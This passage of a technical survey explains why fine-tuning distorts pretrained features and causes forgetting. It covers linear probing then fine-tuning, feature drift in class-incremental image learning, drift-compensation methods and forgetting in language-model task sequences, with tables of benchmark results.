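- $\cos\theta$, the smallest share of any pretrained feature direction that lies outside the span of the training inputs.
- $\varphi$, the misalignment of the starting output layer, with $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_*)^2 - (v_*^\top v_*)^2|$.
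- $\epsilon$, the error in the pretrained features.

The theorem also assumes that the training inputs span fewer than $d - k$ dimensions.

The proof explains why early stopping fails in general. Outside the training span, the features are still the pretrained ones, so the model's predictions there are right only if $v$ is close to $v_*$. A random $v$ starts far from $v_*$. If training moves it close, the conserved quantity implies that the features inside the span have changed too, and $v_*$ gives wrong predictions on the changed features. So at every point in training, the model is wrong on some inputs inside the span or some outside it.

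The limit is informative only when the pretrained features are good. If $\epsilon$ exceeds the term before it, the right-hand side is negative and the limit holds trivially. The theorem also guarantees error only in some direction outside the training span, not in all of them. A companion result shows that as the pretrained features approach the ideal, the ratio of linear probing's error to full fine-tuning's error on unfamiliar inputs approaches zero. On familiar inputs, full fine-tuning has the lower error when the features are imperfect, because it can adjust them to fit the data exactly and linear probing can't.

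Probing first and then fine-tuning should combine the advantages of both. Kumar and colleagues prove this only for perfect pretrained features, where probing alone already gives the right answer everywhere and fine-tuning changes nothing. They did not prove an upper limit on the error for imperfect features, so the evidence for the combined method in that case comes from experiments.

### Tests on ten distribution shifts

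Kumar and colleagues adapted each model to only one task in their image experiments, so their results show accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, not retention over a sequence of tasks. In a sequence, training on later tasks also changes the features that earlier output layers were fitted to.

Linear probing's average lead of seven points on shifted images conceals wide variation:

| Training images → test images | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Difference |
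|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches → photos, paintings and clip art (DomainNet) | 55.5 | 79.7 | +24.2 |
| Photos → art and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 52.4 | 70.6 | +18.2 |
| Photos → photos that mislead classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 27.8 | 45.7 | +17.9 |
| Photos → sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 40.5 | 46.4 | +5.9 |
| Satellite images of North America → Africa and Europe (FMoW) | 32.0 | 36.6 | +4.6 |
| Some kinds of animal → other kinds in the same classes (Living-17) | 77.8 | 82.2 | +4.4 |
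| Small photos → photos from another collection (CIFAR-10 → STL) | 82.4 | 85.1 | +2.7 |
| Some kinds of object → other kinds in the same classes (Entity-30) | 60.7 | 63.2 | +2.5 |
| Photos → a close copy of the same dataset (ImageNetV2) | 71.5 | 69.7 | −1.8 |
| Small photos → a close copy of the same dataset (CIFAR-10.1) | 92.3 | 82.7 | −9.6 |

The first three rows account for most of that lead. The next five favour linear probing by smaller margins, and on the satellite images the uncertainty in the fine-tuning score is nearly as large as the difference. Even so, eight of the ten shifts went the way the theory implies, and the two exceptions were the test sets built to resemble the training data. A shortage of training examples doesn't explain the pattern, since the training sets ranged from about 20,000 images to over a million.

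Full fine-tuning distorted the pretrained features but removed only part of the benefit of pretraining. On the shifted test for the animal photos, a network trained from scratch scored 58%, 20 points below the fine-tuned one.

Probing first and then fine-tuning had the best average on both kinds of image, with 85.7% on familiar ones and 68.9% on shifted ones. Kumar and colleagues also compared versions of the two models that had learned the new task equally well, each scoring 97.2% on CIFAR-10. On the STL photos, the one that had started with probing scored 90.2%, and the one that had started with a random output layer scored 81.8%.

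They tested early stopping by choosing each method's settings, including when to stop fine-tuning, based on accuracy on the shifted test images themselves, which is an unrealistic advantage. Full fine-tuning's average accuracy rose to 61.3%, still below linear probing's 67.1%. On the satellite images alone, full fine-tuning moved ahead, 40.2% to 37.1%.

### How far the features moved

To check the mechanism, Kumar and colleagues measured how far training moved each image's features. Their summary gives a 10- to 100-fold reduction in movement from probing first, but their figures for five datasets range from about 9-fold on the familiar satellite images to about 1,000-fold on the DomainNet sketches. The output layer's starting point may not explain the whole reduction, because the best learning rates after probing also tended to be lower, and lower rates move the features less.

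The linear model also predicts that features outside the training span don't move at all. In the real network that learned to classify animals, the features of shifted images moved by 0.0167 on average, only 11% less than the 0.0188 for familiar images. Shifted features moved less than familiar ones in nine of ten comparisons, as predicted, but full fine-tuning on the satellite images moved them more. A deep network evidently changes its features well beyond the images it trains on. The experiments therefore support the role of the output layer's starting point better than they support the sharp division between changed and unchanged directions.

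### When full fine-tuning does better

The theory requires good pretrained features and a large shift, and Kumar and colleagues tested what happens without them. They replaced the backbone used for the animal photos with an older one, MoCo-v1, whose accuracy on ImageNet was 10% worse. Full fine-tuning then beat linear probing on the shifted images as well, by 71% to 66%. When features are weak, the benefit of improving them can outweigh the harm from distortion. The close copies in the last two rows of the table show the effect of a small shift. A model that fits the familiar data better usually also does better on data that closely resemble them.

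The dependence on the pretrained model also appears outside photography. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on models pretrained on brain recordings (EEG). Full fine-tuning scored lower in 28 of 109 conditions. EEGPT lost accuracy in 19 of its 24 conditions, with an average change of −5.1 points, while CBraMod gained in 19 of 25, with an average of +5.9. The paper attributes the losses to feature distortion, but it did not try probing first or any other remedy that could have confirmed the cause.

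### Whether probing first prevents distortion

Later work has found a second reason why probing first reduces feature change, and has also found conditions in which it fails. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the analysis to nonlinear networks by using the neural tangent kernel. To first order, one pass of training changes the features of an input $x$ by

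$$\eta \sum_i K(x, x_i)\, V^\top \delta_i ,$$

where $K$ is the kernel of the backbone, $V$ is the output layer at the start and $\delta_i$ is the gap between the correct label of training example $i$ and the predicted probabilities. Probing makes the gaps smaller, which is the reason Kumar and colleagues gave. It also makes $V$ much larger. Doubling $V$ doubles the feature change from a given step, but it quadruples the effect of that change on the output scores. The network can therefore correct its answers with less movement in the backbone.

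Tomihari and Sato tested this on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, using 13 text-classification datasets. On one of them, probing increased the norm of the output layer from about 1 to 25, whereas ordinary fine-tuning left it near 1. On another dataset, they rescaled the output layer before full fine-tuning. Larger norms almost always led to smaller feature changes, whether or not probing came first. At the same norm, the features still changed less after probing, so the better starting fit also mattered.

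Small feature changes don't guarantee that a network makes good use of its pretraining. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analysed a linear network in which each input coordinate has its own hidden and output weights. After pretraining, they reset all the output weights to a chosen size. If that size is very large, the hidden weights barely need to move, but the solution stops depending on what pretraining learned. The network best reused and refined its features at the same time when the earlier layer's weights had been relatively small before pretraining.

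Boursier and Flammarion (2026) present a more direct challenge in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. In their model, pretraining has found all but one of the features that the new task needs. Linear probing can't supply the missing feature, so it compensates by giving the existing ones the wrong output weights. Once full fine-tuning begins to learn the missing feature, it has to undo those weights and distorts the old features in the process, so probing first only delays the damage.

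They ran this with 20 known features, one missing feature and 4,000 training examples. To measure how well the features still supported the pretraining task, they refitted the output layer to that task and recorded the remaining error as distortion. Full fine-tuning and probing followed by fine-tuning ended with similar distortion. Training the hidden layer much more slowly than the output layer caused almost no distortion and gave much lower test error, but took many more passes through the data. All three methods reached nearly zero training loss, so the difference did not come from fitting the new task's training data less closely.

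The two results are compatible, because Kumar and colleagues' proof assumes that no feature is missing. Their experiments may have been close to that case. The animal photos came from ImageNet, and the backbone had been pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet images, so it probably needed few new features. On that dataset, giving the output layer a ten times higher learning rate raised full fine-tuning's accuracy on shifted data from 77.7% to 80.4%, but probing first gave 82.6%. Boursier and Flammarion's evidence comes from small synthetic networks, and their guarantee applies in the limit where the output layer adapts infinitely faster than the hidden layer. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that in vision transformers, which are larger, full fine-tuning often lowers performance even after probing when training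 data are scarce.

### New modules in robot models

Developers of robot and driving models face a larger version of the same problem when they attach a new network that produces movements to a pretrained vision-language model. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) warns that gradients from this randomly initialised network can harm the pretrained backbone and proposes blocking them. The paper adds that blocking them makes sense only if the backbone also learns to predict actions directly, as part of its text output.

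In *Wiring Matters* (2026), blocking the gradient from an added module to the backbone raised average success on robot tasks from 85.5% to 96.2%. The model trained without this block did 7.6 points worse than one without the module. It still succeeded every time on tasks that depended mainly on recognising an object, so the researchers concluded that the gradient had damaged the backbone's ability to interpret instructions.

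Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, found that blocking the gradient from the new module can also do harm. They trained driving models with and without this gradient reaching the backbone, and with and without training the backbone directly on action tokens, which encode the planned path as text-like symbols. Letting the gradient through reduced the error in the predicted path by about 25% without action tokens, but made little difference with them. The pattern was the same when they first trained the new module for 100,000 steps on a frozen backbone, much as linear probing does for an output layer. In simulated driving, when both parts trained from the start, letting the gradient through increased progress along the route by about 17% with action tokens and 40% without.

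A gradient from a new module therefore carries both useful information about the task and errors from the module's random initialization. But Hancock and colleagues' driving scores measure only how well the model learned its new task, and a backbone could improve at driving while losing other abilities.

### What carries over to language models

Most fine-tuning of language models keeps the pretrained output layer, because the new task is still to predict the next token. The model starts with an output layer that already fits its features, so it doesn't have the large misalignment $\varphi$ in the theorem. Distortion from a random output layer can't be the main explanation for forgetting in these models.

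The two layers are still linked, though. In the two-input example, if $v$ starts at its ideal value of 1 but the target for (1, 0) changes from 1 to 1.5, training raises both $v$ and $b_1$ to 1.225. The answer to (0, 1) also rises from 1 to 1.225, even though nothing in the new data required this change. A well-fitted output layer protects old answers only to the extent that the new task's targets are consistent with them. In a language model, fine-tuning can also damage the output layer's vectors for tokens that are rare in the new data.

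Some language models, such as reward models, do get a new output layer. A reward model scores responses so that developers can train another model on the scores. It usually has a pretrained backbone and a randomly initialised layer that outputs a single number. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) attributes the weak performance of such models on unfamiliar data to feature distortion. It proposes keeping the original output layer and continuing to train it on text generation alongside the new one, so that the shared features still have to support both.

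*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models that have a new output layer with ones that keep the pretrained layer and compute the score from the language model's token probabilities. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds on the same data with the same loss, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Models with the new layer usually did better when the test responses were paraphrases or translations of familiar ones, while those with the pretrained layer did as well or better on mathematics and code. The researchers attribute the first result to the pretrained layer's sensitivity to exact tokens. The two kinds of model also calculate the score differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distorted features, but any harm from the new layer was too small to remove its usual advantage on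 reworded text.

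## Image-task sequences: how features drift away from the output layer

In a task sequence, training fits each task's output layer to the features that the backbone computes at that time. Training on later tasks changes the backbone, so the features of earlier inputs shift, while the output weights for the old classes may not change. Researchers call this shift feature drift. Drift can make a network fail on images from a task it had already learned, whereas the feature distortion of a single fine-tuning run lowers accuracy on inputs unlike the new data. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, because image collections are easy to divide into tasks with different classes.

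### How the features of old inputs move

For an old input $x$, a small update $\Delta$ to the backbone's weights shifts the features by about

$$g(x;\theta+\Delta) - g(x;\theta) \approx J(x)\,\Delta .$$

$J(x)$ is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each feature and one column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which that feature changes as that weight increases. The new task determines the update $\Delta$, and the old input determines $J(x)$. The old features stay the same only if $\Delta$ lies in directions that don't affect them.

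Over a sequence of updates, the feature shifts add up to about $\sum_t J_{t-1}(x)\,\Delta_t$, where $J_{t-1}$ is the Jacobian just before update $t$. The Jacobian changes along with the weights, so an update late in the sequence can move the old features further than the same update would have at the start. If the output weights $v_c$ for an old class stay fixed, each update changes that class's score by about $v_c^\top J(x)\,\Delta$, so drift perpendicular to $v_c$ does not change the score.

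Later layers compound the changes in earlier ones. With two linear layers, $W_1$ followed by $W_2$, the shift in the features is

$$W_2\Delta_1 x + \Delta_2 W_1 x + \Delta_2\Delta_1 x .$$

The second layer passes on the change in the first and adds its own. The last term is the change in the second layer acting on the change in the first. In a deep network these effects can multiply. If each of twelve layers amplifies its input by 2% more than before, the final features grow by 27%.

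### Separable features and a misplaced boundary

Drift can harm an old task in two ways. It can merge the features of different classes, or it can keep them separate but move them across the output layer's decision boundaries.

Suppose a backbone computes two features, $x$ and $y$. After the first task, the images of class A cluster around (2, 0) and those of class B around (0, 2). The output layer puts the boundary at $x = y$ and labels an image A if $x$ is larger. Each later task then changes the backbone so that all features rotate by about 37 degrees:

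$$\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} .$$

| | Mean of class A | Mean of class B | Distance between means | Label given to A's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After learning A and B | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2.83 | A |
| After one more task | (1.6, 1.2) | (−1.2, 1.6) | 2.83 | A |
| After two more tasks | (0.56, 1.92) | (−1.92, 0.56) | 2.83 | B |

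The classes are still as far apart as they were at the start, but the old output layer now labels typical images from both classes as B. A new boundary that assigns class A wherever $2.48x + 1.36y$ is positive would separate them perfectly. The example also shows why accuracy can collapse suddenly under steady drift. The first rotation caused no error at A's mean, but it reduced the margin $x - y$ from 2 to 0.4, so the second rotation was enough to move class A across the old boundary.

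If the later tasks had instead made the backbone replace both features with their average, both class means would have moved to (1, 1). No output layer could then separate the classes, and the backbone would have to learn the distinction again.

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call the loss of separable features deep forgetting and the failure of the output layer shallow forgetting. They found that replaying a very small store of old images was enough to keep the old classes separable, but the output layer usually needed a much larger store to classify them correctly. With few stored images, the network represents each old class with features that vary in too few directions and a mean that lies too far out, so the boundaries between classes end up in the wrong places.

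### Measuring the two harms separately

The usual test is to train a linear probe on data from all the tasks after the sequence ends and compare its accuracy with the original output layer's. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) uses such probes to evaluate the backbone separately from a shifting decision boundary. The probe would score 100% in the rotation example and perform at chance in the averaging example.

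A good probe score shows that the features can separate the old classes, but not that the network kept what it learned about them, because the probe is trained on old data and may rely on features from another source. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) credits van de Ven and colleagues with this warning, which is especially relevant to pretrained models. A backbone that could separate pianos from guitars before the first task may still do so after the last one, even if it has lost what it learned about them during the sequence.

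*Diagnosing Catastrophe* (2023) partly addresses this problem by also probing the network before it learned each task. Probe accuracy stayed above that baseline through several more tasks, so the network kept some of what it had gained from the task. The paper attributes most of the lost accuracy to a mismatch between the features and the output layer. Realigning the features without changing their geometry, like reversing the rotation in the example, closed about half the accuracy gap between the old output layer and the probe. Changes to that geometry accounted for the other half.

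Drift can also change the scale of the features. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) varied how many features tasks shared and how similarly the tasks used them. In one setting, accuracy fell by 0.26 while probe accuracy fell by 0.12, so more than half of the apparent loss came from a mismatch between the features and the output layer. In another, the features stayed intact but grew larger, and this alone caused errors. For example, if an output layer uses a threshold of 1 to separate two classes at 0.8 and 1.2, amplifying the features by 30% puts both classes above the threshold.

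Many studies of drift instead use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of features for the same inputs. *The Stable Recovery Manifold* (2026) notes that CKA ignores rotations. Its score would therefore stay perfect throughout the example, even after the output layer started labelling all typical images of A as B. A high CKA score means that the inputs keep their relative arrangement, which helps a probe but does not guarantee that the old output layer still works.

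Researchers can also score the network with and without telling it which task each image belongs to. *Transfer without Forgetting* (Boschini, Bonicelli and colleagues, 2022) reports both scores for pretrained convolutional networks after ordinary sequential fine-tuning. On five pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, accuracy was 84.1% with the task known and 19.8% without, which is about what a network would score if it got only the last pair right. On ten tasks of 20 bird species each, accuracy was 36.8% with the task known and 8.6% without, against 86.5% for joint training with the task known. Even allowing for the fact that knowing the task makes guessing easier, most of the failure on CIFAR-10 lay in choosing between tasks, while on the birds the network had also lost much of its ability to tell apart species within a task.

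### The backbone's learning rate

How far features drift depends on how far the backbone's weights move, and the learning rate is the simplest control over that movement. In *SLCA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the learning rate's effect on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of patches. The model had about 86 million weights and was pretrained on the 14 million labelled images of ImageNet-21K. They split each of four image collections into ten tasks with different classes, trained the model on the tasks in turn without reusing images from earlier tasks, and then tested whether it could choose the right class from all ten tasks' classes.

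Earlier studies had used a single learning rate of 0.005 for the whole network. Zhang and colleagues reduced it to 0.0001 for the backbone and raised it to 0.01 for the output layer. The table gives final accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Whole network at 0.005 | Frozen backbone | Backbone at 0.0001 | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photos) | 41.77 | 63.75 | 88.86 | 93.22 |
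| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 26.95 | 34.64 | 71.80 | 79.60 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 40.02 | 60.44 | 68.07 | 88.00 |
| Cars-196 (car models) | 27.57 | 24.51 | 49.74 | 80.31 |

Training the backbone at the lower learning rate added 47 points on CIFAR-100 and 45 on ImageNet-R. At the high rate, the spread across runs on these two collections was 12 to 14 points, which is large but much smaller than the gains. On three of the four collections, training the backbone at the high rate was worse than not training it at all.

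Joint training converged well with the same high learning rate, and slowing the backbone improved the result only marginally, so the damage came from applying large updates to one task after another. Zhang and colleagues call this progressive overfitting, meaning that the backbone fits each new task so closely that it gradually loses both the generality of its pretrained features and what it learned from earlier tasks.

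The main comparison changed both learning rates, but a further test kept the output layer at 0.01 and varied only the backbone:

| Backbone learning rate | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 83.04 | 70.38 |
| 0.0001 | 88.86 | 71.80 |
| 0.00001 | 88.81 | 62.64 |
| 0.000001 | 85.11 | 53.57 |
| 0 (frozen) | 63.75 | 34.64 |

Accuracy suffers when the features change too much or too little. A very low learning rate for the backbone was adequate on CIFAR-100, but ImageNet-R needed more adaptation because its drawings and paintings look unlike the pretraining photographs. A method that prevents drift by barely changing the features can therefore fail to learn the later tasks well.

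Lowering the backbone's learning rate also helped more than elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which is designed to reduce forgetting by penalising changes to the weights that were most important for earlier tasks. At the usual learning rate, EWC reached 47.0% on CIFAR-100, only slightly better than ordinary sequential training. With the lower rate for the backbone, EWC reached 89.3% and ordinary training reached 88.9%, while on ImageNet-R ordinary training was ahead by 1.5 points.

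*SLCA++* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up paper, explains the effect by dividing each update into three parts, which serve the new task, the stability of old tasks and the generality of the pretrained features. It argues that pretraining already supplies the last two, but a high learning rate lets the first overwhelm them. This is more a description than a derivation, because ordinary fine-tuning computes only the new task's gradient, and lowering the learning rate shrinks the whole step, not one part of it. The quadratic bound of Mirzadeh and colleagues offers a simpler explanation. Its limit on forgetting grows with the square of the distance the weights move, and smaller steps usually cover less distance in a fixed training time.

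A change to the loss in the same follow-up paper also suggests that the size of the updates matters. The standard classification loss produces its largest gradients on examples where the model has low confidence. Adding a term that evens out the gradients between high- and low-confidence examples raised final accuracy on the car models from 67.7% to 72.2%. Both results used the slow backbone and a corrected output layer.

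### What remains wrong in the output layer

After each task, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe on all the classes, including those from later tasks. When the backbone had a low learning rate, probe accuracy tended to rise over the sequence, so the features gained more from new tasks than they lost. By the end, the probe came close to joint training and did far better than the original output layer. Most of the remaining drop in accuracy therefore came from the output layer, especially for the birds and cars.

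Drift is only one reason accuracy is low after sequential training. During each task, Zhang and colleagues trained only the output weights for that task's classes, so training never compared the scores of classes from different tasks. This lowers accuracy even with a frozen backbone, whose features can't drift. The frozen model scored 60.4% on the birds with its sequentially trained output layer, but 83.7% after they retrained that layer on all the classes together. On the cars, retraining raised accuracy from 24.5% to 53.4%. Low accuracy with the sequentially trained output layer is therefore not a measure of drift by itself.

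They did this retraining without any old images. When the model finishes a task, their method stores the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of each class's features. It later draws 256 feature vectors per class from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance, and trains the output layer on all of them at once. Combined with the slowly trained backbone, this raised accuracy to 91.5% on CIFAR-100 and 77.0% on ImageNet-R, within 1.7 and 2.6 points of joint training. Accuracy reached 84.7% on the birds, only a point more than with the frozen backbone, and 67.7% on the cars, 12.6 points below joint training.

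### Pretraining without labels

Zhang and colleagues also tested self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. Among transformers pretrained on ImageNet-1K, the self-supervised ones typically fell further below joint training than a supervised one did. Zhang and colleagues propose that self-supervised features need larger changes to fit a classification task, which allows more drift.

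A comparison of two self-supervised models, MoCo v3 and MAE, supports this. They did about equally well after joint training, but MoCo v3 did far better after sequential training with a low learning rate for the backbone. Measured by CKA, joint training had changed MoCo v3's features much less than MAE's. After sequential training, MoCo v3's features also resembled the jointly trained ones, whereas MAE's resembled neither those nor the pretrained ones.

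The size of the gap depends on the learning rate, however. MoCo v3 did better with a backbone learning rate of 0.001 than with 0.0001 on three of the four datasets, by 7 points on the birds. When each model uses the best rate tested for it, and before any correction of the output layer, MoCo v3 falls further below joint training than the ImageNet-21K model only on CIFAR-100, by 7.5 points against 4.4. Its gap is smaller on ImageNet-R, at 4.1 points against 7.8, and on the birds and cars. The two models differ in their pretraining images as well as their use of labels, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of labels. It does show that a learning rate chosen for one pretrained model can exaggerate the forgetting of another.

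### Carrying old class statistics forward

Storing the mean and covariance of each class solves one problem, but these values go out of date as the backbone changes, because they describe the features it computed when it learned the class. In the rotation example, a program that stored (2, 0) for class A and retrained the output layer two tasks later would reproduce the old boundary, even though A's images now lie around (0.56, 1.92).

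Zhang and colleagues made a rough allowance for this in their follow-up paper. Training on new classes can shrink the features of old ones, so they multiplied each stored mean by a factor that falls with the number of tasks learned since it was stored. This changes the mean's length but not its direction. After ten tasks, the factor for the first task is about 0.85.

Rao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Compensating Distribution Drifts in Class-incremental Learning of Pre-trained Vision Transformers*, estimate the movement instead. After each task, they run that task's images through the backbone as it was before the task and as it is now. They then fit a matrix $A$ that turns the earlier features into the later ones as closely as possible, and update the statistics of every old class:

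$$\mu_c \leftarrow A\mu_c, \qquad \Sigma_c \leftarrow A\Sigma_c A^\top .$$

If the new images in the example had rotated the same way as the old ones, $A$ would be the rotation matrix, and the stored mean of class A would move correctly from (2, 0) to (1.6, 1.2). The method depends on that condition because it does not measure how the old images moved.

Their theory shows why one matrix can only approximate how features move. As in Tomihari and Sato's analysis, the movement of an input's features depends on its neural tangent kernel with each training example, so two inputs with similar features but different kernels can move differently. Rao and colleagues therefore also tried a weakly nonlinear map, $c_1Af + c_2\psi(f)$, where $f$ is the feature vector and $\psi$ is a small neural network. The coefficients sum to 1 and start at 0.9 and 0.1, and a penalty discourages heavy reliance on $\psi$.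 A fully nonlinear map overfitted the new task's images and usually did worse than the weakly nonlinear one.

They tested this on the same four collections, again with ten tasks each. The fourth column adds distillation, which penalizes changes in the features of the current images during training, and a set of unlabelled images from elsewhere for fitting the map.

| Pretraining and dataset | No correction | Weakly nonlinear map | Map, distillation and extra images | Joint training |
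|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, CIFAR-100 | 83.14 | 88.69 | 91.48 | 93.56 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-R | 68.56 | 77.05 | 80.00 | 82.74 |
| Supervised, birds | 76.57 | 78.65 | 87.15 | 88.43 |
| Supervised, cars | 54.53 | 74.07 | 80.50 | 83.79 |
| Self-supervised, CIFAR-100 | 73.36 | 81.75 | 86.12 | 88.86 |
| Self-supervised, ImageNet-R | 61.37 | 71.38 | 73.14 | 75.95 |
| Self-supervised, birds | 64.40 | 78.98 | 82.32 | 81.82 |
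| Self-supervised, cars | 60.42 | 77.53 | 80.61 | 81.16 |

With all three measures, accuracy ranged from 0.50 points above joint training to 3.29 below it. The column for the map alone is more useful for identifying causes, because the map leaves the backbone unchanged, so any accuracy it restores was missing only because the output layer didn't fit the features. The map alone closed more than half of the gap to joint training in seven of the eight cases, and up to 84% of it, but only 18% for the supervised model on the birds. In that case, distillation without the map helped much more, raising accuracy to 86.8%.

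The purely linear map sometimes lowered accuracy, for example from 54.5% to 46.8% on the cars with the supervised model. Each task had only about 800 car images for estimating a matrix with about 590,000 entries. Adding unlabelled images raised accuracy to 73.0%, so the main problem was too little data to fit the matrix, rather than drift that a linear map could not describe. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) also found that linear corrections work well in ten-task sequences of small photographs. Applying one to the drifted features raised probe accuracy in every case tested and recovered much of the information about visual concepts that had seemed lost.

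### Drift under low-rank updates

Rao and colleagues corrected drift in a backbone adapted with LoRA at rank 4 rather than fully fine-tuned. They trained about 516,000 weights, or 0.6% of the total, but the features of old images still moved because all the tasks shared one LoRA correction. Drift therefore comes from sharing a changing backbone between tasks, however few weights are trained.

Rao, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*, measured it under both kinds of update. Their correction tracks how the features of about a thousand unlabelled images, along with those of the current task, move during training. It then estimates the movement of each old class from the images whose earlier features were most like it. The figures are averages over the four collections:

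| Pretraining and update | Stale statistics | Corrected statistics | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, full fine-tuning | 66.59 | 78.78 | 88.05 |
| Supervised, LoRA | 76.51 | 83.39 | 88.05 |
| Self-supervised, full fine-tuning | 62.61 | 78.50 | 82.20 |
| Self-supervised, LoRA | 63.02 | 78.06 | 82.20 |

With the supervised model, LoRA lost less accuracy than full fine-tuning and had less to gain from the correction. With the self-supervised model, the two methods' results were almost indistinguishable. The methods also used different optimisers and learning rates, so the table doesn't isolate how much drift comes from the number of trainable weights.

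Rao and colleagues conclude that stale statistics are the main cause of the decline under sequential fine-tuning. Their evidence is stronger for the self-supervised model, where correcting the statistics closed 81% of the gap between full fine-tuning and joint training, than for the supervised model, where it closed 57%. The remaining gap could come from features that no longer separate the classes or from errors in estimating how the features moved.

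### How early the pretrained state fades

Drift affects later tasks as well as earlier ones, because each task starts from the features the previous one left. Boschini and colleagues pretrained a small convolutional network, ResNet-18, on Tiny ImageNet and then trained it on a sequence of CIFAR-100 tasks, replaying some images from earlier tasks but none from pretraining. During the sequence, they tested whether the features could still classify the pretraining images by giving each image the label of its nearest neighbours in feature space.

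This accuracy fell steadily from the first tasks onward. CKA showed that most layers stayed fairly close to their pretrained state, but the last block changed considerably. A randomly initialized network changed far more in every layer during the first task alone. Pretraining therefore slowed the drift but did not stop it, consistent with Mehta and colleagues' finding that pretrained networks forget less.

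Boschini and colleagues argue that only the first task gets the full benefit of pretraining. If so, part of the low accuracy at the end of a sequence may come from learning the later tasks less well to begin with, rather than from forgetting them. Joint training avoids this problem because the network can move away from its pretrained features while fitting all the classes together.

To test whether preserving the pretrained features would help, they kept a frozen copy of the original network. During each new task they penalised differences between the copy's features and those of the network in training, with a learned mask to choose which parts of the image had to match. In the version without replay, the network saw no images from earlier tasks or from pretraining:

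| Task sequence | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty, no replay | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8 | 60.9 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.5 | 49.7 | 75.2 |
| Birds | 8.6 | 38.0 | 78.5 |

Restraining the features during new tasks was enough to recover much of the old accuracy, which is good evidence that their movement had caused much of the loss. It doesn't show why the restraint worked, because the penalty has two effects that would each raise the final score. It keeps useful pretrained features available for later tasks, and it keeps the features of old images aligned with the boundaries the output layer learned for them.

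## Language-task sequences: how much is lost, and whether larger models lose less

A language model uses the same output layer for every task, so it doesn't have the separate class scores that can become mismatched with the backbone in image sequences. But it must infer from the prompt what kind of answer to give, and training on a new task can change how it infers this as well as the knowledge behind the answer. Researchers usually test both the earlier tasks in the sequence and general abilities the model had before the sequence began.

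### The first large sequences

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned several model families on five writing tasks in a fixed order: simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing questions, explaining how two sentences relate, and writing headlines. They made three passes through each task's data at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. After each task they tested general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, which none of the five tasks taught directly.

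Scores fell on all three. The largest model in the main comparison, BLOOMZ with 7.1 billion parameters, dropped from 33.1% to 25.6% on the knowledge benchmark MMLU and from 48.8% to 33.1% on reading comprehension. An earlier round of general instruction training seemed to reduce the loss in one model family. LLaMA-7B fell from 37.3% to 24.1% on MMLU, while Alpaca, the same model after such training, fell only from 39.3% to 29.9%. BLOOM and its instruction-trained version BLOOMZ showed no such difference, and both ended close to the 25% expected from guessing.

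Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TRACE*, built a harder sequence because many instruction-trained models had already seen the tasks in older benchmarks. It has eight tasks with 5,000 training examples each, in this order: classifying opinions in Chinese posts, classifying central-bank statements, summarising council meetings, completing Python code, answering school science questions, two kinds of arithmetic problem, and simplifying German news. They fully fine-tuned five chat models and compared their general abilities before and after the sequence:

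| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Reasoning (BBH) | Questions in 11 languages (TyDiQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 26.1 → 3.5 | 46.6 → 46.4 | 40.2 → 30.1 | 23.5 → 33.2 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 43.1 → 2.1 | 54.6 → 41.9 | 49.7 → 19.5 | 27.7 → 32.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 23.7 → 3.9 | 51.3 → 49.5 | 43.3 → 39.3 | 22.4 → 33.9 |
| Vicuna-13B | 36.1 → 2.8 | 56.2 → 37.9 | 51.3 → 35.2 | 24.9 → 36.9 |
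| Baichuan2-7B | 33.2 → 4.3 | 53.8 → 46.9 | 35.7 → 37.5 | 20.6 → 35.2 |

The collapse in school maths is the best-known result, although the paper reports its size inconsistently. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model starts at 28.8% in the abstract and 43.1% in the results table, and falls to about 2% in both. Multilingual question answering improved in every model, perhaps because two of the tasks were in Chinese and German. Averages hide these differences. The smaller LLaMA model lost only 2.6 points on average over six general benchmarks, even though it lost nearly 23 in maths.

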